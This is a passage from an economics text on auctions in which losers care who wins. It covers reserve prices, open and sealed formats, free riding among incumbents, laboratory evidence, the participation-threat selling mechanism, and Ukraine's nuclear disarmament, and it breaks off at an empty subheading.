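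In the standard theory, a seller should set a reserve above its own value for the asset, accepting the risk of no sale in exchange for a better price. When each bidder is harmed if the other wins, the best reserve can be far below the seller's own value. In a rescaled version of an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu, two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each suffers a harm of 50 if the other wins. If the asset is worth 60 to the seller, the best reserve without the harm would be 80. With the harm and no reserve, both bidders bid their value plus 50, and the price is the lower of the two values (33.3 on average) plus 50, or 83.3. If the seller instead refuses to sell below 60, its average takings are only 70.1, counting the asset as 60 when it goes unsold.

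The reserve costs the seller so much because it reassures the bidders. A firm with a value of 40 that would have bid 90 out of fear now makes no serious bid, and its rival gets the asset for 60. In this example, a zero reserve is best for any seller whose own value is below about 81. Above that point, the best reserve jumps to about 87.

The best reserve for the seller and bidders taken together is above the seller's value, because a sale is efficient only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than the loser's harm. With a harm of 50, the efficient reserve is 75 if the asset is worth 25 to the seller. If it is worth 60, the buyer's value would have to exceed 110, which it never does, so no sale is efficient. The seller still does best by always selling in that case, gaining 23.3 on average, while the two bidders lose 33.3 each.

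Sellers can't apply this result mechanically, for two reasons. A low but positive reserve may allow two equilibria. In the same example, with a reserve of 10, the bidders may ignore it and all bid value plus 50, or those with values below 10 may drop out and let a rival win for 10. The best reserve also generally depends on the number of bidders, which it doesn't in the standard theory with independent private values.

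Where losers benefit from a rival's win, as competitors may after a merger that softens competition, the distortion is reversed. Bidders with high values expect the asset to sell anyway, so they are tempted to let someone else pay for it. Bidders with lower values fear that nobody will buy it, which makes them more eager to bid. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that this can lead a range of bidders to offer exactly the reserve price. Chance then determines which of them wins, and the winner may not be the one with the highest value.

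### When an open auction raises more

In an open auction, bidders can see who is still competing, so they can base their bids on the harm they would suffer if one of those rivals won, rather than on an average across all possible winners. Das Varma (2002), in *Standard Auctions with Identity-Dependent Externalities*, found that an open auction can earn the seller more than a sealed one if these harms are large and not reciprocal, meaning that the rival a bidder fears most doesn't fear that bidder in return.

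In an invented example, three bidders each value the asset at about 10. Bidder 1 would lose 6 if bidder 2 won, bidder 2 would lose 6 if bidder 3 won, and bidder 3 would lose 6 if bidder 1 won. There are no other harms. In a sealed second-price auction, each bids its value plus the average harm from losing, which is 3, so the bids and the price are all about 13.

Now let the price rise openly to 14 with all three still in. If bidder 1 quits, 3 has nothing to fear from 2 and quits as well, which leaves the asset to 2, the one rival that 1 fears. Staying in is better for 1, whichever of the others leaves first:

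- If 2 leaves, 1 can leave too. Bidder 3 wins, which costs 1 nothing.
- If 3 leaves, 2 has no reason to stay. Bidder 1 wins at 14 and is down 4 instead of 6.

The same holds for the other two, so nobody quits until the price reaches 16. Then one bidder quits, a second follows at the same price, and the seller collects 16 instead of 13. Das Varma calls the benefit of waiting to see who remains an option value, and finds that it keeps bidders in until relatively high prices. Simultaneous exits like this occur in his equilibrium, and bidders regret their bids less often than in sealed auctions. In an earlier version for three bidders, *Standard Auctions with Identity Dependent Externalities* (2000), he also found the open auction more efficient. When harms are reciprocal, only the bidders' stand-alone values determine who wins.

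The ranking can reverse, because it depends on what happens after a bidder quits. In the example with two equilibria, suppose bidder 1 leaves an open auction at a price of 13. Bidder 2 now faces only bidder 3, and it won't pay more than 12 to stop bidder 3 from winning, so it leaves too. Bidder 1 loses 2 instead of the 6 it would have lost in the race. A bidder who looks ahead would therefore leave before bidder 3 does, and the seller would get at most 14 instead of 16.

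Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2013), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities*, studied auctions in which two incumbents each suffer if an entrant wins but don't mind losing to each other. In an open auction, an incumbent can leave early and let the other bid against the entrant. If values range from 0 to 100 and the harm is 70, an incumbent that values the asset at 80 should leave when the price reaches 60 if all three are still bidding, and one that values it below 50 should try to leave at once. The remaining incumbent then stays until the price reaches its value plus 70, or 100 if that is lower. In a first-price sealed auction, neither incumbent can see whether the other is still competing, so both bid more aggressively than the entrant, and the seller earns more on average than in the open auction.

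They tested these predictions in a Chinese university laboratory with 45 people in open auctions, 45 in sealed auctions, and another 30 in sealed auctions where losers suffered no harm. Incumbents in the open auction often left early, though less often than the theory predicts. As predicted, the sealed auction raised more money and the entrant won it more often, while the open auction was more efficient. One rule may have increased the number of early exits. If both incumbents tried to leave at a price of zero, they had to bid against each other for the right to leave, and from this they could tell that leaving was worth paying for.

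A seller's choice between the two formats should therefore depend on who gets the asset when a frightened bidder drops out. If the feared rival gets it, an open auction keeps bidders from dropping out. If someone else will outbid that rival, an open auction makes it easier to leave the expense to them, and the temptation to do so can even keep bidders from taking part.

### Telling fear from high value

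A bid of 16 may come from a bidder who values the asset at 16 and doesn't care which rival wins if it loses, or from one who values it at 10 and would lose 6 if a rival got it. The seller can't tell which from the price. Even the engine makers' willingness to lose money on the Singapore order is ambiguous. An airline that has bought one company's engines finds it costly to switch, so part of the loss may have been an investment in later sales to the same airline, and the value of those sales belongs in v.

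In an open auction, a bidder with a high value stays in whoever else is bidding, while a pre-emptive bidder leaves as soon as the feared rival does if the price is already above its own value. Hu and colleagues could check this directly because they had assigned the values. When two bidders were left, incumbents dropped out close to their own value if the other was an incumbent, and close to their value plus the harm they would suffer from the entrant winning if the other was the entrant. Entrants had no such harm to avoid and should have stopped at their own value, but a considerable number regularly bid higher, which the economists attributed to spite. Overbidding is therefore weak evidence of pre-emption unless it varies with the rival.

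With sealed bids, the comparison has to be made across many auctions. Kuehn (2016), in *Estimating Auctions with Externalities*, made it for timber sold by the US Forest Service. Sawmills had been accused of bidding to keep timber from their competitors. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2007, Ross-Simmons alleged that Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for sawlogs for this reason. Kuehn compared how the same type of company bid against mills, which compete in selling lumber, and against loggers, which have no mills. For any assumed level of harm from losing to a competitor, the bids imply a distribution of timber values. Kuehn looked for the level at which this distribution was the same for both types of rival.

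By this estimate, losing a tract to another mill cost a mill 10% to 18% of the part of its valuation that varies between bidders. Mills generally bid more than loggers, which Kuehn attributes to rivalry among mills rather than a higher value for the timber. In 4.2% of the auctions, the tract went to a bidder who didn't value it most. For example, a logger might value a tract at 100, while a mill values it at 95 but would lose 12 if another mill got it. The mill will pay up to 107 to keep the tract from the other mill, so it may outbid the logger even though it would lose nothing if the logger won.

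The method assumes that the mix of bidders doesn't reflect the value of the timber. If mills turn up together at the tracts that suit milling best, they will bid more there even if they don't care whether another mill wins. Kuehn allows for some differences between tracts that the data don't record, but the more closely attendance follows value, the harder it is to tell whether mills bid more because the timber is worth more to them or because they care who wins.

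Reserve prices offer another test of whether losers care who wins. If bidders expect about the same harm from losing to any rival, they should either not bid or bid well above the reserve. The width of the gap between the reserve and the lowest bids estimates the harm. Bidders who care only about their own value should leave no such gap. An analyst needs bids from many similar sales to see the gap, and unequal harms would make its edges less clear.

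An observer of a single sale has only circumstantial evidence, such as Questcor's haste to bid for Synacthen once it had a rival. Leaving the asset unused is weaker evidence, since firms also shelve assets they had hoped to use.

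## Why some parties stay away or leave the bidding to others

In an auction without externalities, a bidder is never worse off for taking part, because it can stop bidding if the price goes too high. When losers care who wins, taking part can leave a bidder worse off, because its presence changes how much its rivals will pay. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that a likely winner and a likely loser can each do better by staying away, even though neither escapes the harm from the sale.

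### A winner who should have stayed at home

Suppose three bidders each value an asset at 6, and all of them know these harms:

| New owner | Loss to bidder 1 | Loss to bidder 2 | Loss to bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | – | 2 | 8 |
| Bidder 2 | 5 | – | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 4 | – |

Bidders 1 and 3 fear each other most. Bidder 1 will pay up to 6 + 10 = 16 to stop bidder 3, and bidder 3 will pay up to 6 + 8 = 14 to stop bidder 1. Bidder 2 won't pay more than 10 to stop either of them. If all three bid, bidder 1 wins, pays 14 and ends up with 6 − 14 = −8.

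If bidder 1 stays away, bidder 3 competes only with bidder 2. Losing to bidder 2 would lower bidder 3's payoff by only 1, so bidder 3 stops bidding at 7. Bidder 2 would pay up to 10 to stop bidder 3 from winning, so it wins at 7, and bidder 1's payoff is −5 instead of −8.

| | All three bid | Bidder 1 stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 14 | 7 |
| Bidder 1 | −8 | −5 |
| Bidder 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Bidder 3 | −8 | −1 |
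| Total | −4 | 0 |

Everyone except the seller gains if bidder 1 stays away. But bidder 1 can't get the same result by attending and bidding low, because it would be tempted to bid more. When bidder 2 is about to win at 7, bidder 1 could take the asset for slightly more and end up with a payoff of about −1. Bidder 3 knows this and will bid up to 14 to stop bidder 1 from winning, so bidder 1 has to either pay 14 or lose 10.

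Staying away helps bidder 1 only if it expects bidder 3 to bid. If bidder 3 did not bid, bidder 1 could beat bidder 2 at a price of 8 and end up with a payoff of −2.

The option of staying away also helps predict the outcome of the earlier example in which two bidders may or may not race each other. Either bidder can avoid an expected race by staying away and letting bidder 3 win. Jehiel and Moldovanu conclude that if bidders first decide whether to attend, the asset will sell for about 12 rather than 16.

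### A loser who withdraws to calm a rival

In the next example, the values stay at 6 but the harms change. Bidders 1 and 3 still fear each other most. Bidder 1 would lose 10 if bidder 3 won but only 1 if bidder 2 won. Bidder 3 would lose 8 if bidder 1 won and 5 if bidder 2 won. Bidder 2 would lose 4 if bidder 1 won and 2 if bidder 3 won.

If all three bid, bidder 1 again wins at 14, and bidder 3 loses 8. If bidder 3 withdraws, bidder 1 has little left to fear and will pay only 7 to stop bidder 2. Bidder 2 will pay up to 10 to stop bidder 1, so bidder 2 wins and bidder 3 loses 5. Bidder 3 does better by staying away because its participation frightens bidder 1 into buying the asset, which is the worst outcome for bidder 3.

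Bidder 3 needs to be confident that bidder 2 will bid before withdrawing, because there is a second equilibrium in which bidder 2 does not bid. In that equilibrium, bidder 1 gets the asset whether or not bidder 3 takes part, so bidder 3 gains nothing by withdrawing.

Jehiel and Moldovanu use this logic to explain the Perrier fight, with BSN as bidder 3, the Agnellis as bidder 1 and Nestlé as bidder 2. Their explanation works only if the Agnellis were bidding partly to keep Perrier from BSN. That is hard to reconcile with the Agnellis' stake in BSN, which would have given them a share of its gains.

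The invented Perrier figures suggest a simpler motive for staying out. If BSN stays out, Nestlé beats the Agnellis at a price of 13, and BSN loses 3. If BSN takes part, it may end up buying Perrier at 13 and losing 7 (6 − 13 = −7). BSN would therefore rather let Nestlé pay to stop the Agnellis. Neither explanation fits BSN's later bid for Exor.

### Making an absence believable

A bidder who might still enter at the last minute worries its rivals almost as much as one who is already there. Some sales make it easy for a party to rule out a late bid. Many tenders require bidders to buy a prospectus and lodge a security deposit by a deadline, and a company that misses it can't bid. In a contest with a preliminary round, such as the lobbying to host the Olympic Games, a city can stay out of the final by skipping the lobbying.

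A bidder can commit to staying out by giving up the means or the motive to bid. A sports team could sign another player for the same position, or spend nearly all its league's budget rules allow. BSN did so by selling its Perrier shares. Jehiel and Moldovanu concede that none of these commitments is perfect, and they don't know whether any team has used player signings this way.

### Letting another incumbent pay to keep a newcomer out

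*Free riding* means enjoying a benefit that someone else pays for. Established firms are often tempted to free ride when several of them fear the same entrant, because any one of them can protect the others by buying the asset.

Suppose only an inefficient firm, C, can use a patent. As in the earlier patent examples, the market price is 100 minus total output. Firms A and B make the product for 20 per unit and C makes it for 40, which the patent would cut to 36. If C got the patent, the price would fall from 45 to 44 and C's profit would rise from 25 to 64, a gain of 39. A's and B's profits would each fall from 625 to 576, a loss of 49.

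A and B would therefore each pay up to 49 to keep the patent from C, which would pay at most 39. Whichever buys it will leave it unused. If the patent cut C's cost to less than 32, C would gain more than either rival would lose, and it would outbid them.

But A and B would each rather the other bought the patent, since the buyer pays 39 for something it can't use and the other pays nothing. If A expects to be the buyer, it does better to stay away, because B will then buy. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that such a market has no equilibrium in which all three firms are certain to take part.

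If A and B both take part, each may gamble that the other will pay. In their survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose the laboratory holds a second-price auction, and A and B each choose at random between bidding just over 39 and bidding nothing. A firm that bids pays 39 if the other doesn't bid, and half of that on average if the other does. A firm that doesn't bid loses 49 if the other doesn't bid either. Bidding and not bidding are equally good when each firm bids with a probability of about 34%.

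There is then a 44% chance that neither A nor B bids and C gets the patent for nothing. In that case A and B together lose 98, two and a half times what C gains, although either could have prevented it by paying 39.

### Whether to publish the list of bidders

Staying away changes the outcome only if the other bidders know about it. In the first example, if bidder 1 stays away without bidder 3 noticing, bidder 3 still bids almost 14 and wins. Bidder 1 then loses 10 instead of the 8 it would have lost by attending. A seller that keeps the list of bidders secret therefore gives bidder 1 a reason to attend, and sells for 14 instead of 7.

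However, a seller that hides the bidders' identities gives up the extra revenue that Das Varma found in some open auctions.

When incumbents are free riding, the seller may earn more if everyone can see who is taking part. If participation is hidden, staying away is the same as bidding nothing, so A and B may still each hold back in the hope that the other will buy. The laboratory then has a 56% chance of selling at 39 and otherwise gets nothing, so it receives 22 on average. If A publicly and irrevocably withdraws before B decides, B knows that nobody else will stop C, so B buys the patent for 39. But if A and B must decide at the same time, both may stay away.

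A seller should therefore keep the list of bidders secret if one bidder's absence would make the others less worried about losing, and announce withdrawals as they happen if incumbents are waiting for each other to pay. A seller that can commit in advance can do more by threatening that, if a bidder stays away, the asset will go to the rival that bidder fears most.

### When losers gain from the sale

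A sale can help the losers too, for example when a merger softens competition. The purchase then works like a public good, because the losers share the benefit but only the buyer pays.

Suppose two bidders have private values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each gains 30 if the other buys the asset. The asset is worth nothing to the seller, who holds a second-price auction with a reserve of 10. The equilibrium is:

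- a bidder whose value is below 20 doesn't bid
- a bidder whose value is between 20 and 40 bids exactly 10
- a bidder whose value is above 40 bids its value minus 30

Suppose two bidders face a reserve price of 10, and each gains 30 if the other buys. A bidder with a value of 15 would gain only 5 by buying at the reserve, so it waits, because the other bidder will probably buy. A bidder with a value of 30 would gain 20 by buying at the reserve, which is better than no sale but worse than the 30 it would get if the other bought. It therefore bids just enough to ensure a sale and doesn't try to outbid a willing rival. A bidder with a value of 50 would gain 40 by buying at the reserve, so it competes until the price reaches 20, where winning and losing both bring it 30.

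The middle group produces the bunching at the reserve price. In 4% of auctions neither bidder bids, so the asset goes unsold even though a sale to either would have benefited both.

The bunching also affects whether a seller should set a reserve price or charge an entry fee. In the standard theory, a suitable entry fee can raise as much revenue as a reserve price. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that when losers benefit from the sale, the reserve price typically raises more.

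### How students bid when they could free-ride

A company that stays out of the bidding leaves no bid to analyse, so the evidence on free riding comes mainly from laboratory experiments, where the experimenters set how much each participant values the asset and how much another bidder's win would harm them.

Experiments with students can show whether people discover these strategies by themselves and which auction rules make free riding easier, but not how large the harms are in a real industry. Companies also have far more money at stake than students, more time, and paid advisers. Students who have already come to the laboratory can bid nothing or leave at once, but they can't sell their shares or miss a registration deadline. The experiments therefore test free riding more directly than they test the two cases of public withdrawal.

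Hu and colleagues ran the clearest test, using the auctions described earlier, in which an entrant's win cost each of two incumbents 70. Students kept the same role for 25 paid rounds but faced different opponents each round. The results below are from the last 12 rounds, when the students had some experience.

In the open auction, a price clock rose until only one bidder remained. Incumbents with values of 50 or less should have left before the clock started, but they did so only 34.7% of the time. The estimated rate fell from 68% for a value of 0 to 9% for a value of 50. Of the 30 incumbents, two always left before the start when they had such low values, and eight never did. Incumbents with higher values almost never left before the start.

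Not all of these exits were free riding. Entrants with low values also left at once 13.9% of the time, although they had nothing to gain by it. Some students with low values may have seen no point in competing, which probably also explains part of the incumbents' 34.7%.

The economists compared the open auction with a sealed first-price auction. The predictions in brackets use the values that the students actually drew.

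| | Open auction | Sealed auction |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant won | 9.4% (0.6%) | 20.0% (17.8%) |
| Efficient outcome | 76.7% (100%) | 66.1% (85.6%) |
| Average price | 73.0 (63.7) | 76.0 (67.9) |

Entrants won less often in the open auction, even though it made free riding easier, because an incumbent could see when it was the only one left to stop the entrant. In the patent example, B sees this when A publicly withdraws.

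The difference in entry just misses statistical significance, partly because there were only three sessions of each format. The difference in average price isn't significant either, though it is when all 25 rounds are included. Entrants' overbidding pushed up prices in the open auction and became more common as the session went on. Entrants won 17 of the 180 open auctions and lost money in nine of them. Prices also varied much more in the open auction, so a cautious seller might prefer sealed bids even if the average prices are equal.

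In their efficiency figures, Hu and colleagues called an outcome efficient if the winner had the highest willingness to pay, which for an incumbent included the 70 it would lose if an entrant won. But when an entrant won, the two incumbents lost 140 between them, more than any bidder's value. Every win by an entrant was therefore inefficient for the bidders as a group if we add up their gains and losses, as in a harm table. Neither measure includes consumers, who might still have gained from the entry.

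The size of the harm also matters. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, the economists set the harm at 20 instead of 70, and it had very little effect on how students bid. People may need to face a large loss before they think about who else could prevent it.

### Holding back together is harder

An incumbent can hold back and free ride on entry deterrence only if the other incumbent pays to keep the third bidder out. If both incumbents would benefit from the third bidder winning, both have to hold back.

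Suppose bidders 1 and 2 value an asset at 10 and bidder 3 values it at 8, but 1 and 2 would each gain 5 if 3 won. In a second-price auction, 1 and 2 can both bid below 8, let 3 win and gain 5 each. If bidder 1 outbid 3 instead, it would pay 8 and gain only 2. But if 1 expects 2 to bid 10, holding back lets 2 win, so 1 may as well bid 10 too. Both then gain nothing. Economists call this a coordination failure, because both would prefer the equilibrium in which 3 wins but neither can reach it alone.

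*An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in first-price and second-price auctions. Each auction had three bidders who knew all the numbers, and one bidder's win either harmed or benefited the other two. Coordination failure was more common than free riding. Participants often failed to stand aside when a third bidder's win would have helped them, and they were less inclined to leave the bidding to each other when it would have hurt them. The economists infer that people react more strongly to a harm than to a benefit.

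A general tendency to bid too much could produce the same pattern. *First-Price and Second-Price Auctions with Externalities* (2022), by the same four economists, had found that participants often bid more than the equilibrium amount, especially in second-price auctions. This raised the seller's revenue and lowered efficiency, above all when the externality was a harm. *Auctions with Externalities* (2023) added auctions in which bidders had incomplete information, and found similar tendencies and no evidence that participants learned from experience. Overbidding makes people less likely to stand aside when they should, and less likely to free-ride, so the comparison doesn't isolate how they feel about harms and benefits.

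Park and colleagues also found more coordination failure and less free riding when the auction had an inefficient equilibrium as well as an efficient one. This fits the example above, where bidder 1 has no reason to hold back unless it trusts bidder 2 to hold back too.

### When no incumbent can keep the entrant out alone

In the auctions discussed so far, a single purchase is enough to stop an entrant. When several licences are for sale, the incumbents may all have to buy, which can make it easier to share the cost. If there are two licences, each incumbent can buy one, as Jehiel and Moldovanu point out in their survey. But each then depends on the other to buy.

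Goeree, Offerman and Sloof (2004), in *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multi-Unit License Auctions*, studied this problem with 144 students in Amsterdam. In each auction, two incumbents and an entrant competed for six identical licences, with a limit of three each. Each bidder privately drew a value between 0 and 100 that applied to every licence it bought. If the entrant got even one licence, each incumbent lost 50 in some sessions, 100 in others and nothing in a third set.

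The ascending auction has two equilibria. In one, the incumbents each bid for three licences to try to drive the entrant out. In the other, which economists call demand reduction, all three bidders ask for only two licences each from the start, so demand equals supply and everyone pays nothing. Demand reduction is an equilibrium however large the harm, because if one incumbent takes only two licences, the other can't stop the entrant from getting at least one.

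The students' auctions ended as follows:

| Outcome of the ascending auction | No harm | Harm of 50 | Harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders split the licences at or near a price of zero | 60.4% | 25.5% | 30.3% |
| Bidders made a serious attempt to drive a rival out | 7.2% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| Bidders began such an attempt but soon gave up | 8.1% | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Other | 24.2% | 37.7% | 30.3% |

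Even with a harm of 100, students split the licences at low prices more often than they fought. When they fought, both incumbents usually had high values, above about 60 with a harm of 50 and above about 40 with a harm of 100. An incumbent with a low value risked paying more than the licences were worth to it and still suffering the harm if the other incumbent gave up.

In many auctions, the incumbents started by bidding for three licences each, then bid for fewer when the entrant wouldn't leave. Once one incumbent did this, the entrant was certain to get in, so the other had no reason to keep bidding for three. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, an incumbent had a reason to keep bidding after the other left, because it could still stop the entrant by itself.

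This may explain why the two experiments found different results for entrants. Entrants did better under sealed bids when there was one asset, but the format made no significant difference to them when there were six licences, and they won at least one licence in 81% to 85% of the auctions with harm. Goeree and colleagues used a sealed auction in which winners paid their own bids, so splitting the licences at a price of zero was no longer an equilibrium. The sealed auction raised about twice as much as the ascending auction, averaging 182 against 93 when the harm was 50, and 196 against 102 when it was 100.

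A regulator that wants to help newcomers should ask whether a single incumbent can block them. If so, sealed bids probably help. If incumbents can only block them together, newcomers may do well whether bids are sealed or open, and the stronger argument for sealed bids is revenue.

Students in the sealed auction also bid less than predicted when their values were low. In theory, an incumbent that places no value on the licences should still bid about 8 for each when the harm is 50, and about 17 when it is 100. But students with low values were unwilling to bid more than the licences were worth to them. They may have wanted to avoid paying too much for a licence and still suffering the harm, and a company's managers could well feel the same.

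Goeree and colleagues also checked whether small stakes explained the results. After 15 rounds, they ran one more with payoffs ten times as large, and most results were about the same. The students had spent the 15 rounds in the same groups of three, which might have helped them learn to cooperate. But they still split the licences about as often in the final round, when there were no later rounds in which cooperation could benefit them. Even the larger payoffs were small compared with a licence that decides a company's future, so the check is better evidence that the students weren't being careless than that companies would behave the same way.

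### Paying the losers

Losers have less reason to fear the sale or stay away from it if the winner compensates them. Weiland (2008), in *Allocation, externalities, and the fair division approach*, tested this idea with an asset that the bidders own jointly. The motivating case was neighbouring towns choosing where to put a profitable but polluting plant.

In one version, each town states what the plant is worth to it and how much damage it would suffer if another town got it. The plant goes to the town whose stated value is largest once the other towns' stated damages are subtracted. That town pays the others for their damage and shares the remaining surplus equally with them. Suppose three towns value the plant at 60, 40 and 30, and each would suffer damage of 10 if another town got it. The first town wins with a surplus of 60 − 20 = 40. It pays the other two 23.3 each, and all three end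 up 13.3 better off.

The weakness is that a town can gain by exaggerating its damage. Participants misreported a great deal, but efficiency fell only slightly. The best results came from a simpler version, in which each bidder stated only the surplus it expected to create and the winner shared out the full amount it had stated. In all versions, a loser's damage was the same whichever rival won, so the experiment couldn't show how well compensation works when bidders fear one owner more than another.

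## The seller's best procedure: threats and payments from those who do not buy

A seller that wanted as much money as possible would charge the losers rather than compensate them. Losers will pay if they believe that the asset will otherwise go to the owner they fear most. In their paper on nuclear weapons, Jehiel and colleagues worked out the most that a seller can collect this way when it knows every value and harm and can commit to its plan.

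### How the procedure works

The seller's main tool is a *participation threat*, an announced plan for the asset if a given party refuses to take part. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each party i, find the worst harm w(i), which is i's loss if the owner it fears most gets the asset.
2. Announce that if i alone refuses to take part, the asset will go to that owner.
3. If everyone takes part, give the asset to the efficient owner, or keep it if every possible owner would do more harm than good.
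4. Charge each party the difference between how it fares under this outcome and how it would fare under the threat. The new owner i pays v(i) + w(i). Any other party j pays w(j) minus the harm that the new owner will do to it.

The seller also takes a token amount off each payment, so that accepting is slightly better than refusing.

With the invented Perrier figures, Nestlé is the efficient owner and the payments are:

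| Company | Payoff if it alone refuses | Payoff before payment if Nestlé wins | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnelli | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nestlé | −4 | 10 | 14 |
| BSN | −9 | −3 | 6 |

The seller collects 20, compared with 13 in the auction. BSN pays 6 even though it gets no part of Perrier, because it would lose 9 if the Agnellis owned Perrier but loses 3 if Nestlé does. After paying, each company is as badly off as it would have been if the seller had carried out the threat.

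No other procedure can raise more. The seller can't charge a party that refuses, so refusing costs a party at most w(i), and no procedure can leave it worse off than that. Together, the parties therefore lose at most the sum of their worst harms. The combined payoff of the seller and the parties can't exceed the total under the efficient owner, or 0 if it is best for the seller to keep the asset. The seller gets whatever the parties don't, so the most it can collect is:

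- revenue = sum of the worst harms + max(0, best total of value minus harms)

In the Perrier example, this is (1 + 4 + 9) + 6 = 20.

### The patent and the two incumbents

In the first patent example, A fears B most, because B's ownership would cost it 76. B and C both fear A most, because A's ownership would cost each of them 111. These worst harms add up to 298. The best total is 219, with A as owner, so the laboratory collects 298 + 219 = 517.

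A pays the full 517 (441 + 76). B and C pay nothing because A's ownership is already the worst outcome for them. In the ascending auction, A paid only 387 because B dropped out at that price. Now the laboratory makes A a take-it-or-leave-it offer, backed by the threat of selling to B. A gets the patent either way, so the extra 130 is just a transfer from A to the laboratory.

Suppose two incumbents have no use for an asset, but each would lose 5 if an entrant got it. The entrant values it at 3. Selling to the entrant would produce a total value of 3 − 10 = −7, so the seller keeps the asset or gives it to an incumbent that will leave it unused. The seller charges each incumbent 5, collecting 10 in total. The entrant pays nothing because the seller has no loss to threaten it with.

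In an ordinary auction, an incumbent that decided to bid would pay only about 3 to outbid the entrant. Jehiel and Moldovanu also consider a seller that can use threats but can charge only the party that gets the asset. Such a seller could get 5 from one incumbent, so charging both incumbents doubles its revenue.

These examples illustrate the main results of the 1996 paper. Parties that don't get the asset may pay, as BSN does. Not selling is also the most profitable choice whenever each possible owner would cause more harm than the asset is worth to that owner.

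The outcome is also efficient for the seller and the parties taken together, even though the seller cares only about money. The threats fix what each party ends up with, so any increase in the total goes to the seller. In the earlier auction with two equilibria, the seller preferred the inefficient one, in which bidders 1 and 2 competed and the seller received 16 rather than 12. With threats, the seller would sell to bidder 3, the efficient owner, and collect 22, of which bidder 3 would pay 14 and the other two bidders 4 each.

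Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this with the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights. Here, though, the seller also chooses the parties' outside options.

Anyone whose interests the seller ignores may still lose. In the earlier example of a patent that only a high-cost firm, C, could use, C would gain 132, its two rivals would lose 92 each and consumers would gain 114. A seller that wants only revenue would charge the rivals 92 each and leave the patent unused, collecting 184. If the seller gives consumers' gains the same weight as revenue, it should sell to C for 132 and charge the rivals nothing, giving up 52 in revenue so that consumers gain 114.

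### Why everyone takes part

The seller also needs a plan in case several parties refuse. If two or more refuse, it gives the asset to the first participant on a fixed list. If all refuse, it keeps the asset. It charges each participant the difference between how well that participant does and how well it would have done by refusing too, minus the token amount. If this difference is negative, the seller pays the participant, but that never happens when everyone takes part.

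If one of the two incumbents refuses, the entrant gets the asset and the other incumbent loses 5, even though it agreed to pay. But that incumbent would also have lost 5 by refusing, since the entrant would then have been the only participant. The seller therefore charges that incumbent nothing and gives it the token amount.

Each party is better off by the token amount if it takes part, whatever the others do. Taking part is therefore a *dominant strategy* for every party, so the procedure has only one equilibrium, unlike many of the auctions discussed earlier.

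The parties would do better if they all boycotted the sale. The seller would keep the asset, nobody would pay, and the two incumbents would lose nothing instead of 5 each. But any party that broke the boycott could get the asset for slightly less than its stand-alone value, so the entrant would accept. The boycott would therefore need side payments to hold. Jehiel and colleagues find that such payments can usually make the members better off, though a seller that foresees a particular agreement can design terms that tempt a member to leave it.

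### Destroying the asset

The 1996 model assumes that the seller's continued ownership harms no one. This makes sense for a laboratory with no products of its own, but not for a state with nuclear weapons. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) allows for harm from the seller's own possession and also lets the seller destroy the asset. The later version, *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design* (Lu, 2007), works out when the seller should do so.

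A seller can profit by destroying the asset and charging those it harms. Suppose a state has a weapon worth 2 to it that would cost 1 to destroy. There are no buyers, but two neighbours each lose 5 as long as the state keeps the weapon. By threatening to keep it, the state can charge each neighbour 5 for its destruction. The state then ends up with 10 − 1 = 9, instead of the 2 it would get from keeping the weapon. In this simple case, destruction is profitable when the neighbours' combined harm exceeds the weapon's value to the state plus the cost of destroying it.

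The seller can also threaten to destroy the asset. Suppose a lighthouse is worth 4 to a shipping company, whoever owns it. The company has no reason to pay to influence who owns the lighthouse, but it will pay up to 4 if the owner threatens to demolish it. In general, Lu's seller threatens to leave the asset with whichever holder, possibly the seller itself, is worst for the party that refuses to pay. It threatens destruction only if that party would benefit from every possible holder.

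### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Russia had removed the smaller, tactical weapons by May 1992. About 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers remained, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Mariana Budjeryn's history of Ukraine's disarmament. Ukraine gave these up too, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

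Jehiel and colleagues list what Ukraine received in return. The United States first pledged $175 million. In 1994 it provided $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling weapons, and President Clinton added $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine wanted $3 billion to finish dismantling the weapons.

The three economists think Ukraine's disarmament resembles the case in which a seller does best by not selling. The United States and Russia had no use for Ukraine's old weapons, but they feared that other countries, particularly in the Middle East, would obtain them or the material inside. Keeping the arsenal working would have cost Ukraine an estimated $5 billion or more a year. By giving up the weapons, Ukraine ruled out a sale that the two countries feared, and they rewarded it for doing so. The economists present this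 as one element of Ukraine's strategy rather than a full explanation.

#### What Ukraine controlled

Ukraine couldn't launch the missiles on its own. Budjeryn explains in the 2025 discussion that only Russia's president had the equipment and codes to authorise a launch. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine. The general was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without that code, so Kravchuk's veto depended entirely on the general's loyalty.

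Historians have had more trouble establishing who held the warheads. Roman Popadiuk, the first American ambassador to independent Ukraine, wrote in *American-Ukrainian Nuclear Relations* (1996) that only Russian troops had direct access to the missiles. But Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, learned from Ukrainian officials in 1993 that Ukrainian personnel ran the warhead storage sites. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him, and Budjeryn has corrected her own account.

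Without launch codes, or plants to enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium, Ukraine would have struggled to turn the arsenal into a lasting deterrent, so the arsenal's stand-alone value was probably low. But a country that holds warheads it can't fire can delay handing them over or lose track of them, so the harm that others feared could still be large. Under the theory, a seller should take payment for not selling when the value is low and the harm is large.

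#### What the payments were for

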